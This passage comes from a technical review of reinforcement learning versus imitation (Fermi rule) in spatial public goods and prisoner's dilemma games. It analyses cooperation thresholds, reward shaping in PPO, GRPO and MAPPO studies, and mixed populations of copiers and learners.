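Other lattice studies vary what the learners know. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) uses learners whose state is only their own last action. On a full lattice, most of them defected in the weak prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation persisted at high temptation, where it disappears under the Fermi rule. Mangold and colleagues attribute this to the players learning that nobody earns anything if everyone defects.

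The learners' continued cooperation may have a simpler explanation. Even introspective players continue to cooperate in the weak prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating among defectors earns the same payoff as defecting. The learners also chose at random 2 per cent of the time, which alone keeps about 1 per cent of them cooperating. A run in which cooperating among defectors earned slightly less than defecting would test whether the players had learned to avoid universal defection.

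Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, gave learners more information by including in each player's state its own last action and the exact number of other contributors in the group, which makes ten states instead of three. Cooperation appeared at r/5 ≈ 0.534, or r ≈ 2.67. The threshold in their evolutionary baseline was r/5 ≈ 0.96, or r ≈ 4.8, which matches the threshold for copiers who update together in Zheng and colleagues' study.

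Li and colleagues also let each player cooperate in some of its five groups and defect in others, and this change, rather than the extra information, may explain the drop from 3.29 to 2.67. Players could then reward or punish a particular group, which is impossible when one action applies to all five. Cooperation rose in two abrupt steps as r increased. In some regions, high and low levels of cooperation alternated in a checkerboard pattern, which helped cause the first step but hindered the second.

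More information did not always increase cooperation. Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours on a 50×50 lattice from one to 12, and cooperation was highest with three. With one neighbour, learners cooperated only by random choice. With 12, they had 13 states to learn about, many of which occurred too rarely for reliable estimates. Even after two million rounds, these learners switched actions often and rarely cooperated for more than one round at a time.

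The number of neighbours, which Ku and colleagues treat as a measure of information, also changes the game. With 12 neighbours, a player's action has only a twelfth of the influence on each neighbour's average payoff. With one neighbour, the relationship is often one-sided because each player draws its own neighbours. If the draws are independent, there is only a one-in-four chance that the neighbour has also drawn the player. Otherwise, the neighbour has no reason to respond to the player's actions. To isolate the effect of information, one could keep four neighbours and vary how many of their actions a player sees.

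### When Q-learners cooperate less

Ku and colleagues also placed learners on a scale-free network. Players with few neighbours cooperated fairly often, while the hubs almost always defected. Under copying, the hubs usually cooperate and support cooperation around them. A baseline on a square lattice cannot show this reversal because every player has the same number of neighbours.

Q-learners can also cooperate less than copiers on a square lattice. At r = 4.0, *GRPO-GCC* (2025) reports about 41 per cent cooperation for Q-learners and just under 60 per cent for copiers. At r = 4.4, *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) reports about 76 per cent cooperation for copiers, while Q-learners settled into a mixed state that favoured neither action. Both papers mainly test deep reinforcement learning.

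These results are consistent with a lower threshold for Q-learners. Cooperators among the copiers die out at r = 4.0 and 4.4 if players collect payoffs from only one group, so the copiers in these papers presumably collected payoffs from all five of their groups, for which the benchmark threshold is 3.74. If Zheng and colleagues had counted all five groups and the learners' threshold had stayed at 3.29, the gap between the two thresholds would have been 0.45 instead of 1.30. A lower threshold also does not guarantee more cooperation at higher r, where copiers can form large clusters.

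Some recent studies change the learners' reward, which adds another difference from copying. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a player's reputation to that player's reward. Reputation runs from 0 to 100, rising by one point after cooperation and falling by one after defection. Giving reputation more weight increased cooperation, though the cooperators' clusters were less compact than under copying. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), the reward includes the average payoff of a player's neighbours, which is weighted more heavily when the neighbourhood has a good reputation.

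This kind of reward shaping makes cooperation more attractive before any learning takes place. If reputation is the whole reward, a player gains by cooperating whatever its neighbours do. A matching baseline would replace the payoff in the Fermi formula with the same combined reward. Exploration can also depend on reputation. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), players with a poor reputation explore more and can repair it by cooperating, while those with a good reputation explore less. Copiers would then need a mutation rate that varies with reputation in the same way.

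### The case for replacing imitation

In a review published in April 2026, Zheng and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning as an alternative to imitation across evolutionary game theory. They hold that models of copying often fail to match experimental results, partly because copiers need to know what others earn. Copiers also respond to present payoffs, while reinforcement learners consider the long-term results of their own choices. They add that psychology and neuroscience support learning from consequences as an account of how animals and people behave.

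The review's most ambitious claim is that reinforcement learning can explain cooperation, trust, fairness and the sharing of resources in the same way. Models based on copying have usually needed an added mechanism, such as reputation or a particular network, to produce these behaviours. In the studies reviewed, they can emerge without one if players have long memories (small α) and value the future (large γ).

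The trust game is one example. One player decides whether to invest money with another. The investment grows, and the second player either returns some of it or keeps everything. A selfish second player would keep everything, so a selfish investor who expects this would not invest. But in experiments, people invest about half of their money on average and receive about 37 per cent of the gains back. The review describes a simulation in which two Q-learners take turns in the two roles, with a separate table for each role. Trust and repayment became common when α was small and γ was large, and the result also held for players arranged in a line.

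The review supports this account with an experiment in which experienced participants trusted each other much less when a repeated game had a known end than when it could continue indefinitely. This is good evidence that people consider the future, but it does not show that they learn as Q-learners do, because a player who understood the game and reasoned about later rounds would behave similarly.

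The evidence on fairness comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and about half of responders reject offers below 20 per cent. In one simulation, two Q-learners chose among low, equal and high offers and acceptance thresholds. They first abandoned combinations that led to failed deals, then settled on either equal or low offers. Equal offers became common when players had long memories and valued the future, because a responder could give up a little now to get better offers later.

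The two-player simulations do not separate the effect of learning from that of repetition. Sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in repeated games. A copier with only a fixed offer and a fixed acceptance threshold cannot punish a partner for an earlier round, while the Q-learners in the fairness study remember what both players did in the previous round. A suitable baseline would have copiers play the same repeated game with strategies that depend on the previous round. The review does cite one comparison on a lattice, in which players that learned whether to raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds were fairer than copiers.

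The simulations also run for much longer than any experiment. In their 2024 study, Zheng and colleagues ran the lattice game for 500,000 rounds before measuring how α and γ affect cooperation. Participants in the laboratory experiments described earlier usually played fewer than 100 rounds with the same neighbours. After so few rounds, the random starting values would still considerably influence a Q-learner with α = 0.1, especially in states it had rarely visited. The long-run level of cooperation among Q-learners therefore does not predict what people would do in those experiments.

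The review's conclusion is more cautious. Zheng and colleagues call the two approaches "complementary" and say that reinforcement learning is not a superior replacement for imitation. They note that people switch between ways of making decisions, and they cite models that combine copying with learning. They also acknowledge that few behavioural experiments have directly tested the basic assumptions of reinforcement learning, and that other models of limited rationality may reproduce the same human behaviour. They therefore call for systematic comparisons with other learning rules, based on fit to experiments and predictive power.

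## Deep reinforcement learning measured against the Fermi rule

Each Q-learner in the 2024 lattice study needed only a table of six values, but tables become unwieldy when a player has to distinguish many more situations. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable weights that turns numbers describing the situation into a choice. In 2025, a group led by Zhaoqilin Yang at Guizhou University in China applied several such methods to the lattice public goods game and compared them with the Fermi rule. In three papers, *TUC-PPO* (July), *GRPO-GCC* (October) and *MAPPO-LCR* (December), the neural-network learners cooperate much more than the players using the Fermi rule. However, only the neural-network learners receive a reward for cooperation on top of their game payoff.

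### How PPO adjusts a player's choices

All three papers build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating what each action is worth and taking the better one, as Q-learning does.

The network in *TUC-PPO* has about 4,600 weights. Its inputs are the player's current action, the number of cooperating neighbours and the share of cooperators on the whole lattice. From these it calculates a probability of cooperating and a value V, which estimates the player's total future reward and counts later rewards for less. Training repeats the following steps.

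1. Each player draws an action at random, using the network's probabilities, and receives its reward.
2. The program calculates how far the result differed from the network's estimate. This error is the reward plus γ times the new V, minus the old V. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 3 and a V of 200 both before and after, the error is 3 + 198 − 200 = 1.
3. The program adds the errors of later rounds, each weighted by 0.94 times the weight of the round before. The sum is called the advantage, A. It is positive if things went better than expected after the action.
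4. The program changes the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one become less likely. It also improves the estimates of V.

One lucky batch of results could change the probabilities too much in step 4, so PPO limits what the learner can gain from a large change. Let q be the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

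min(q·A, clip(q)·A)

where clip(q) equals q between 0.8 and 1.2 and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. Suppose a player cooperated with probability 0.5 and the advantage was positive. The expression rises until the new probability reaches 0.6 and is flat beyond that, so this result gives no reason to go further. If the advantage was negative, the expression stops improving once the probability has fallen to 0.4. PPO also adds a small bonus for entropy, or randomness, which keeps the learner from settling on one action too early.

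The other two papers use variants of PPO. One uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from DeepSeekMath, a project to improve mathematical reasoning in language models. GRPO replaces the value estimate with a comparison of rewards. The program draws eight candidate actions for each player, calculates their rewards, then subtracts the mean reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. The other paper uses MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), which keeps the value estimate but calculates it from the actions of all players on the lattice. The players still choose their actions from three inputs like those above.

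### Cooperation at three enhancement factors

Each paper compares its learners with Fermi-rule imitators and Q-learners on a 200×200 lattice, with cooperators starting in the lower half and defectors in the upper half. The table shows results from *TUC-PPO* at r = 3.3, *GRPO-GCC* at r = 4.0 and *MAPPO-LCR* at r = 4.4.

| r | Learners with added reward | Same learners without it | Q-learners | Copiers |
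|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 100% | 0% | under 40% | 0% |
| 4.0 | over 90% | close to 0% | 41% | just under 60% |
| 4.4 | 100% | 0% | just under 50% | 76% |

At r = 3.3, the rewarded learners were all cooperating within 20 iterations, while the copiers took nearly 300 to reach full defection.

The third column matters most for the comparison with the Fermi rule. At r = 4.0 and r = 4.4, most copiers cooperate, but learners defect if their only reward is their own game payoff. The same pattern appears when the papers vary r. Copiers start to cooperate at about r = 3.7, whereas PPO, GRPO and MAPPO players without an added reward defect until r reaches 5, and all cooperate above 5. So between 3.7 and 5, replacing copying with deep reinforcement learning eliminates cooperation, and the added reward restores it.

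The Q-learners also receive only their own payoff, and their cooperation does not collapse. But their results are hard to interpret, because at most 60 per cent of them cooperate even at r = 6. At that value, contributing raises a player's own payoff by one point whatever the others do, so a successful learner would nearly always contribute. When one neighbour switches, the player's payoff changes by 2.4 points, which may hide the effect of the player's own choice. The papers do not give the Q-learners' learning rate, exploration rate or states. A cooperation rate near one half may therefore reflect poor learning more than willingness to cooperate.

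### Why learners defect until r reaches 5

In all three papers, a player belongs to five groups of five and adds up its payoffs from all of them. A cooperator pays one unit into each pot and gets back r/5 from each. Cooperating therefore changes its own payoff in the current round by

5 × (r/5) − 5 = r − 5

This is negative below r = 5, whatever the neighbours do, so a learner that compares the results of its own two actions will find that defecting gives a higher payoff. All three methods have their thresholds at r = 5. At exactly that value, the two actions give the same payoff and the outcomes are mixed. In *TUC-PPO*, about half of the plain PPO runs end in full cooperation, and in *MAPPO-LCR* an average of 42.5 per cent of MAPPO players cooperate.

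GRPO's comparison closely resembles introspection. If the other players' choices stay fixed while the program evaluates the eight candidates, it compares what the player would earn by cooperating with what it would earn by defecting. At r = 4, with four cooperating and four defecting candidates, the cooperating ones earn one point less. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the program gives them advantages of −1 and the defecting ones +1. The advantages would be the same at r = 4.9, where cooperating earns only 0.1 points less. Only the sign of the difference matters, which helps to explain why the threshold is so sharp.

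Plain PPO players that converge to defection have learned the more profitable action under their reward, although *TUC-PPO* calls this convergence "pathological". Copiers cooperate below r = 5 because a defector next to a block of cooperators copies a neighbour who earns more thanks to that block, even though switching lowers the defector's own payoff by 5 − r points. At r = 4.0 this mistake benefits the population. With nearly 60 per cent cooperation, copiers average between 8 and 9 points each, while the PPO players earn close to nothing.

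The papers attribute the Fermi rule's weaknesses partly to its lack of foresight. But the plain PPO players cooperate less than copiers at every r between 3.7 and 5, even though their discount factor of 0.99 gives considerable weight to future rewards. Foresight can support cooperation only if a player's choice noticeably affects what its neighbours do later, and the training signal for that effect may be very weak.

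### Why copiers start at 3.7 here and at 4.59 in the Q-learning study

The Fermi threshold of 3.7 is lower than the 4.59 that Zheng and colleagues found for copiers on the same kind of lattice, but the two values are based on different payoffs. Zheng and colleagues count only the payoff from the group centred on the player, whereas the deep-learning papers count all five groups, for which the usual threshold is 3.74. Flores and colleagues, whom Zheng and colleagues cite in support of their value, treat these as two separate games and call the one-group version the "focal" public goods game.

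The choice of noise could also shift the thresholds, but it cannot explain the whole gap. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) varies how much cooperators contribute, which is equivalent to varying K. On the square lattice, the lowest threshold was about 4.3, at a noise level of about 0.25. Its low-noise results match those of the one-group game, in which cooperators die out below r = 5. So no value of K would bring the one-group threshold down to 3.7.

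None of the three deep-learning papers reports the K of its copiers or whether they update one at a time or together. The r at which cooperators begin to survive is nevertheless close to the benchmark in all three, so that part of the baseline appears to be set up correctly. *MAPPO-LCR* reports full cooperation among copiers from r = 5.1, while the usual value is 5.49. The difference could come from a different K or from the fairly small lattice, which can lose its last defectors by chance. Szolnoki and colleagues used lattices of 400 to 1,600 sites a side.

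Counting payoffs from all five groups instead of one lowers the copiers' threshold from r = 4.59 to 3.7. Selfish learners should still switch to contributing at r = 5, because that is where contributing starts to raise a player's own payoff in both games. This makes the Fermi rule a harder baseline to beat when all five groups count. In the one-group game that Zheng and colleagues used, plain PPO would have trailed it over a much narrower range of r.

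### What the added rewards do

In *MAPPO-LCR*, the added reward is ζN/4, where N is the number of cooperators in the group centred on the player, including the player itself. The paper sets ζ = 3. A player who cooperates raises N by one and so earns an extra 0.75. The total effect of cooperating on its reward in the current round is

r − 5 + 0.75 = r − 4.25

Cooperating should therefore become the better choice at r = 4.25. In the simulations, all players defect up to r = 4.3 and all cooperate from r = 4.4. At r = 4.3 the gain from cooperating is only 0.05 points, which may be too small for the players to learn about in 1,000 iterations.

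For other values of ζ, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5 − ζ/4, so a modeller can put the threshold almost anywhere by choosing ζ. With ζ = 3, most or many copiers still cooperate between r = 3.7 and r = 4.3, while none of the rewarded learners do. With ζ above about 5.2, the calculation puts the learners' threshold below that of the copiers. The paper tests values from 0.5 to 10 and says that very large ones make the game's own payoffs less meaningful.

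The added reward in *GRPO-GCC* goes only to cooperators and depends on the share g of cooperators on the whole lattice. Their payoff is multiplied by 1 + g(1 − g), which is 1.25 when half the population cooperates and falls to 1 when nobody or everybody does. Suppose that cooperators are scattered at random. The other members of a player's five groups fill 20 places, of which 20g go to cooperators on average. A defector then earns 4rg, and a cooperator receives

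(4rg + r − 5)·(1 + g(1 − g))

When half the population cooperates, a cooperator at r = 3.6 receives 5.8 × 1.25 = 7.25 and a defector receives 7.2. At r = 3.5, the cooperator receives 6.9 and the defector 7. Cooperation should therefore begin to spread from an even mixture at some r between 3.5 and 3.6, and the paper reports that cooperation appears from r = 3.6.

The formula also predicts where cooperation stops spreading. As g approaches 1, the bonus shrinks until both actions bring the same reward.

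| r | Cooperation at which both actions bring the same reward | Cooperation reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 85% | about 85% |
| 4.0 | 92% | over 90% |
| 4.6 | 98% | about 98% |

This calculation uses no neural network, no foresight and no clustering. A population of introspective players with low noise and the same bonus would settle at about the same levels. The close match suggests that the bonus formula determines how much the GRPO players cooperate, and that the learning method mainly determines how quickly they reach that level.

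*TUC-PPO* mixes a player's payoff with a term called team utility. For a cooperator, team utility is its payoff from the group centred on itself, r(n + 1)/5 − 1, where n is the number of cooperating neighbours. For a defector, it is zero, however well the group does. The term therefore counts part of a cooperator's own payoff a second time, although its name suggests a measure of the group's welfare.

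The weight of the team term depends on past rewards. If the paper's formula uses the standard S-shaped function, the weight stays slightly above one half as long as both kinds of reward have been positive in total. With equal weights, cooperating changes the mixed reward by half of

(r − 5) + (r(n + 1)/5 − 1)

If all four neighbours cooperate, this is positive above r = 3, and if two do, above r = 3.75. Between these values, cooperating is advantageous only when enough neighbours cooperate, as in a stag hunt, so a population can end up with either full cooperation or full defection. The simulations end in one or the other, and the switch from mostly defection to mostly cooperation occurs within this range.

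The paper's title refers to a second addition, a constraint that penalises the population when average team utility falls below 0.5. As the formulas are written, this penalty is calculated from rewards players have already received. It does not depend directly on the network's weights, so it provides no gradient for updating them. The mixed reward therefore probably produces most or all of the effect.

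### Copiers without the added reward

In each paper, the plain PPO, GRPO or MAPPO players are the right control for the effect of the added reward on the learners, because they differ from the rewarded players mainly in that term. None of the papers reports a run in which the copiers compared payoffs that included the added reward. The copiers' threshold is 3.6 or 3.7 in all three papers even though the added rewards differ greatly, as we would expect if the copiers always compared ordinary payoffs.

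The same rewards would probably help copiers too. At r = 4, as calculated earlier, a cooperator on a straight border earns 9.4 and the defector opposite earns 5.6. With half the population cooperating, the bonus from *GRPO-GCC* raises the cooperator's payoff to 11.75 and its lead from 3.8 to 6.15. A cooperator that sticks out from the border normally earns 4.6, while the defector beside it earns 7.2. The bonus raises the cooperator's payoff to 5.75, which nearly halves the gap. The reward from *MAPPO-LCR* would add 2.25 to the lead on the straight border, but it would not help the cooperator that sticks out, because both players there have two cooperators in their own group.

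These calculations suggest that copiers with the added reward would begin to cooperate below r = 3.7, though only a simulation can show how far below. That simulation would require changing only the payoffs in the Fermi formula. The group's next model, *LMFPPO-UBP*, adds unbalanced punishment and needs a similar control, in which copiers face the same punishment.

### Results over 50 runs

The headline result of *TUC-PPO* at r = 3.3 comes from a single run. The paper also reports 50 repeat runs at each r, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.21 for average cooperation at r = 3.3. The paper reports that each run ended with either all players cooperating or none, so the middle of the interval, 0.12, corresponds to full cooperation in six of the 50 runs. The other intervals can be converted to numbers of runs in the same way.

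| r | 95% interval for average cooperation | Runs ending in cooperation, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.00–0.16 | 4 |
| 3.3 | 0.03–0.21 | 6 |
| 3.4 | 0.44–0.72 | 29 |
| 3.5 | 0.76–0.96 | 43 |
| 3.6 | 0.94–1.02 | 49 |

The paper states at one point that all players cooperate when r is at least 3.3, but its table supports a threshold of about 3.6 for reliable cooperation, which the conclusion also gives. This is only slightly below the 3.7 at which copiers start to cooperate. The learners' advantage is more in their level of cooperation, since they reach 100 per cent almost immediately and copiers do not reach it until r exceeds 5.

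*GRPO-GCC* includes a table that gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.67 for cooperation at r = 4.0, although cooperation in the plotted run exceeds 0.9. The average of 0.54 is no better than the result for copiers. But the table is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. For example, it gives plain GRPO an interval of 0.35 to 0.81 at r = 4.9, whereas the text reports no cooperation below r = 5. Until someone repeats the runs, it is unclear how often the rewarded GRPO players beat copiers at r = 4.0.

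The results in *MAPPO-LCR* are more consistent. All 50 runs ended in full defection at each tested value of r below 4.4, and all 50 ended in full cooperation at r = 4.4. None of these repeated comparisons include the copiers, so the papers do not show how much the copiers' results vary between runs.

### Learners who cooperate without an added reward

An earlier paper from the group, *PPO-ACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is an exception to the pattern. It used only the player's own payoff as the reward, but trained the network in two phases. The network first learned for 1,000 iterations at r = 5.0. The program then reset the players' actions, kept the network and lowered r. At r = 4.0, all players in the plotted run cooperated from the second iteration onward, while plain PPO players all defected and 57 per cent of copiers cooperated.

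The intervals imply that about 39 of 50 runs ended in cooperation at r = 4.0. At r = 3.0, where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by two points per round, about 31 did, compared with about 20 at r = 3.2. If the players were responding to payoffs in the second phase, runs should not have ended in cooperation more often at the lower r.

A likely explanation is that the first phase often produces a network that cooperates almost every time. A policy-gradient learner can only learn from actions it tries, so players that never defect cannot learn that defection yields a higher payoff. In the plotted run at r = 3.0, everyone cooperated from the second to the fifth iteration, then defection spread and took over by the 27th. A lack of exploration would produce the same success that Yang and colleagues attribute to what the network has learned about cooperation.

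This property is even stronger for copying without mutation, because copiers who reached full cooperation at a high r would keep cooperating at any lower r. In a comparable baseline, copiers would also play the first phase and carry over their strategies, since they have no network.

Learners can also cooperate below r = 5 if the entropy bonus is large. In *MAPPO-LCR*, MAPPO players did so without the cooperation reward once the weight of the bonus, ρ, exceeded 0.01. If one ignores later rounds and any rescaling of the advantages, the player maximises its payoff plus ρ times the entropy of its choice. The best probability of cooperating is then

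1 / (1 + exp[(5 − r)/ρ])

This is the formula for introspection, with ρ in place of the noise K. At r = 4.4, it gives 23 per cent cooperation when ρ is 0.5 and practically none when ρ is 0.001, the paper's usual value. Some of the cooperation at high ρ therefore comes from random choice. The paper compares the entropy bonus to mutation and notes that a large bonus prevents full cooperation above r = 5.

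### Information, shared networks and time

With or without the added reward, deep learners have more information than copiers. A copier sees one neighbour's action and payoff. The players in *TUC-PPO* and *MAPPO-LCR* know the cooperation rate of the entire lattice, which a person in a large population would not normally know. The value network in MAPPO also receives all 40,000 actions as input during training. This information alone does not produce cooperation below r = 5, because the plain learners have it too and still defect. It could still help the rewarded learners coordinate, which could be tested with a run that withholds it.

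All 40,000 players on the lattice also share one network, whereas the Q-learners of Zheng and colleagues each had their own table. When cooperating turns out well for some players, the update makes everyone in a similar situation more likely to cooperate. Successful behaviour therefore spreads across the whole lattice in one update, while copying spreads it only from neighbour to neighbour. The shared network is probably also one reason whole populations tend to end up with the same action. Giving each player its own network would separate the effect of the learning method from that of pooling everyone's experience.

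This makes the comparison of speeds misleading. Learners reached full cooperation at r = 3.3 in 20 iterations, and copiers reached full defection in nearly 300, but an iteration is not the same for both. In one iteration, a learner's network adjusts to the results of all players, while a copier normally compares itself with one neighbour about once. If the aim is an efficient algorithm, computing time would be a fairer measure. If the aim is to explain behaviour, the number of rounds each player experiences is more relevant.

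The run lengths also differ. In *TUC-PPO*, PPO players trained for 1,000 iterations, while copiers and Q-learners ran for 10,000. The copiers had more time to settle, so the difference in run length does not explain the learners' advantage. Close to the copiers' threshold, however, 10,000 steps may be too few. Szolnoki and colleagues ran up to 100,000 steps, and a population that will eventually lose its cooperators can still contain many of them after 10,000.

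### Starting from all defectors

The half-and-half start affects copiers and learners differently. Copiers keep their starting strategies until they copy someone else, so cooperators start in a large block that survives at first. Learners draw a new action from the network in every round. In the *GRPO-GCC* run at r = 3.6, cooperators and defectors were mixed across the lattice after one iteration, and the original border had disappeared.

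This difference matters most when everyone starts as a defector. All three papers present such runs as evidence that learners can escape a state that copiers using the Fermi rule cannot. In *TUC-PPO*, for instance, the learners reached full cooperation within 40 iterations at r = 3.5. The copiers remain stuck only because the papers' simulations include no mutation.

The learners' networks begin with random weights, so many players cooperate in the first round whatever the initial layout. At r = 3.0, cooperation in TUC-PPO rose to about 50 per cent before it declined to zero. The closest equivalent for copiers is a random start with half cooperators, which Szolnoki and colleagues used in their simulations.

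Adding rare mutation would make it possible for copiers to leave all-defection, but it might not lead to cooperation quickly. A single mutant would usually be surrounded by defectors and switch back before a large enough cluster of cooperators formed. Copiers have a much better chance when their first moves are random, and they can then sustain cooperation above about r = 3.7. The rewarded learners in *MAPPO-LCR* started from all defectors at r = 4.1 and kept defecting.

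## Populations that mix copying with reinforcement learning

The models compared so far put copiers and learners in separate populations. Other models mix them, so a player who follows the Fermi rule may copy a neighbour who is a learner. Some of these mixed populations cooperate more than either pure population, and others cooperate less than both.

Modellers have used three designs:

- Fixed types: each player keeps one rule throughout. In *Reinforcement learning explains various conditional cooperation*, for example, a chosen share of players on a square lattice use Q-learning and the rest use the Fermi rule.
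- Random switching: each player changes between the rules by chance, so everyone copies in some rounds and learns in others.
- Blended rules: everyone follows a single rule that has features of both copying and learning.

According to Yang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues combined Q-learning with the Fermi rule in the public goods game.

### Learners and profiteers in a snowdrift game

In *A memory-based spatial evolutionary game* (Pi, Feng and Deng, 2024), players switch at random between the Fermi rule and Q-learning. A player is a "profiteer" while copying and a "learner" while using Q-learning. They play a snowdrift game with R = 1, P = 0, S = 1 − r and T = 1 + r, where r here measures the strength of the dilemma. The players occupy a 50×50 square lattice or a small-world network (a ring with some links rewired at random).

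In each round, a learner becomes a profiteer with probability p, and a profiteer becomes a learner with probability q. The long-run share of learners is therefore q/(p + q). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, this is 38.5 per cent, or about 962 of the 2,500 players, and the simulations averaged 961 learners.

A learner's state is the number of its neighbours who cooperated, and the learner chooses at random 10 per cent of the time. Both kinds of player use a payoff that includes earlier rounds. With a memory of five rounds and a decay factor of 0.5, the latest round counts fully and each earlier round in memory counts half as much as the one after it.

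With these memory settings and r = 0.6, raising q while holding p fixed increased cooperation on both networks, so the mixture produced more cooperation than copying alone. Because cooperation kept rising with the rate of switching to learning, the results are no evidence that a mixture would also produce more cooperation than learning alone.

The payoffs may explain why learners help at r = 0.6. A single cooperator among defectors earns 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, the same as each defector next to it, so a copier comparing the two finds no difference. But one of these defectors would earn 2.2 by cooperating, so a learner with accurate estimates of immediate payoffs would switch, and can thus restore cooperation where copying gives it no advantage.

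At r = 0.3, a single cooperator among defectors earns 2.8 and its neighbours earn 1.3, so copying alone spreads cooperation. With a long memory, populations made up only of profiteers, the players who copy, reached full cooperation. A population that includes learners cannot stay at full cooperation, because learners explore and because a player surrounded by cooperators earns 5.2 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. When half the players were learners, a longer memory reduced cooperation. Pi and colleagues conclude that mixing profiteers and learners fosters cooperation, but this holds only for some values of r and some memory lengths.

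Memory also affects the two rules differently. A memory of ten rounds with a decay factor of 0.9 multiplies steady payoffs by 6.5, which has the same effect on copiers as dividing K by 6.5. For learners, only 15 per cent of the reward's weight falls on the round in which they took the action. The rest reflects earlier actions, which probably makes it harder to learn what each action is worth.

### Why learners help in strong dilemmas and hurt in weak ones

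In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in a population where some players always copy under the Fermi rule and others always use reinforcement learning. Their network is a scale-free hypergraph, in which a link can join more than two players and a few players belong to many groups. The learners reduced cooperation when the dilemma was weak and increased it when the dilemma was strong.

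A simpler model shows how such a reversal can arise. Amaral and Javarone (2017), in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, mixed Fermi copiers with "innovators", who update by introspection and have no memory. In a large well-mixed population, let x be the share of cooperators, m the share of introspective players and D the average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors. With W as the Fermi probability of copying someone who leads by D, cooperation changes at the rate

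dx/dt = (1 − x)·[(1 − m)x + m]·W − x·[(1 − m)(1 − x) + m]·(1 − W)

The first term counts defectors who start to cooperate. A copier must meet a cooperator to switch, which happens with probability x, while an introspective player can switch without meeting one. The second term likewise counts cooperators who start to defect. The table gives the long-run cooperation for R = 1, P = S = 0 and K = 0.1 when half the population cooperates at the start.

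| Introspective players | Cooperation at T = 0.8 | Cooperation at T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 98% | 18% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |
| All | 84% | 34% |

Copiers eventually all use whichever action earns more, because an action that nobody uses cannot be copied. Introspective players keep using both actions when the payoff difference is small compared with K, so they lower cooperation where copiers would all cooperate and raise it where copiers would all defect. Q-learners who explore would have a similar effect, so the reversal that Xu and colleagues found need not depend on foresight or on what the learners have learned.

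In this model, at T = 1.2, a population with 10 per cent introspective players reaches more than half the cooperation level of a fully introspective one. This happens because copiers spread the cooperation that the introspective players keep reintroducing.

Xu and colleagues also found more cooperation in smaller groups. In a public goods game with a fixed enhancement factor r, we would expect this under any update rule, because contributing reduces a player's own payoff more in a larger group. At r = 2.5, the reduction is 0.17 in a group of n = 3 players and 0.5 in a group of five. A modeller could test whether group size affects learners and copiers differently by changing n while keeping r/n constant.

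### Mixtures that cooperate less than either pure population

In the well-mixed model, the level of cooperation in a mixed population always lies between the levels in the two pure populations. On a square lattice, Amaral and Javarone found that it can fall below both. They simulated 10,000 players of the same game at K = 0.1, where cooperators in a population of only copiers die out at about T = 1.04. When T was between 0.8 and 1.03, a population with equal numbers of copiers and introspective players cooperated less than either pure population.

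When T = 1.02, an introspective player inside a block of cooperators earns 4 by cooperating and 4.08 by defecting, so at K = 0.1 it defects 69 per cent of the time. When it defects, a copier next to it earns 3 and will almost certainly copy the defector if it compares their payoffs. Defection can therefore start in the middle of a cluster, where copying alone could never introduce it.

Introspective players also introduce cooperation among defectors, but it doesn't spread. An introspective player surrounded by defectors earns nothing from either action, so it cooperates half the time. When it cooperates, a neighbouring defector earns 1.02 and copies it only about once in 27,000 comparisons. Introspective players therefore break up the copiers' clusters of cooperators without starting new ones.

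At T = 1, the number of defecting copiers peaked when 20 per cent of players were introspective, although a higher share of introspective players leaves fewer copiers to defect. Mixed populations also cooperated less than either pure population on a triangular lattice, a random network and a scale-free network, in each case near the temptation at which cooperation in a pure population drops.

### Mixtures that cooperate more than both pure populations

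Mixing copiers with players who reciprocate can have the opposite effect. *Emergence of cooperation in a population with bimodal response behaviors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines the Fermi rule with tit-for-tat, under which a player does to each neighbour what that neighbour last did to it. Tit-for-tat is a fixed response, not a form of learning, but the study shows how an intermediate optimum can arise.

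The game is the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, and players can treat each neighbour differently. A player using the Fermi rule copies the share of neighbours its role model cooperates with. Payoffs are averaged per neighbour and K is 0.025, equivalent to K = 0.1 with total payoffs. Pure copiers therefore stop cooperating at about b = 1.037, close to the usual value for that noise level.

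When types were fixed and b = 1.2, populations made up only of copiers ended in full defection. Populations made up only of tit-for-tat players cooperated in about half of their interactions, because half the starting moves were cooperative and each pair soon settled into mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In mixed populations, cooperation was highest when 52 per cent of players used tit-for-tat.

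Some tit-for-tat players start out in several cooperative relationships and earn a lot. Neighbouring copiers adopt their high rate of cooperation, and the tit-for-tat players respond by cooperating with them. With too few tit-for-tat players, copiers form large groups among themselves in which defection spreads. With more than 52 per cent, practically all copiers cooperate, and the remaining defection is between pairs of tit-for-tat players. If tit-for-tat players make up a share ω of the population, such pairs account for ω² of all links, and about half of them are locked in mutual defection. Cooperation is then

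1 − ω²/2

This is 86 per cent at the optimum and 68 per cent at ω = 0.8, both well above the results for the pure populations.

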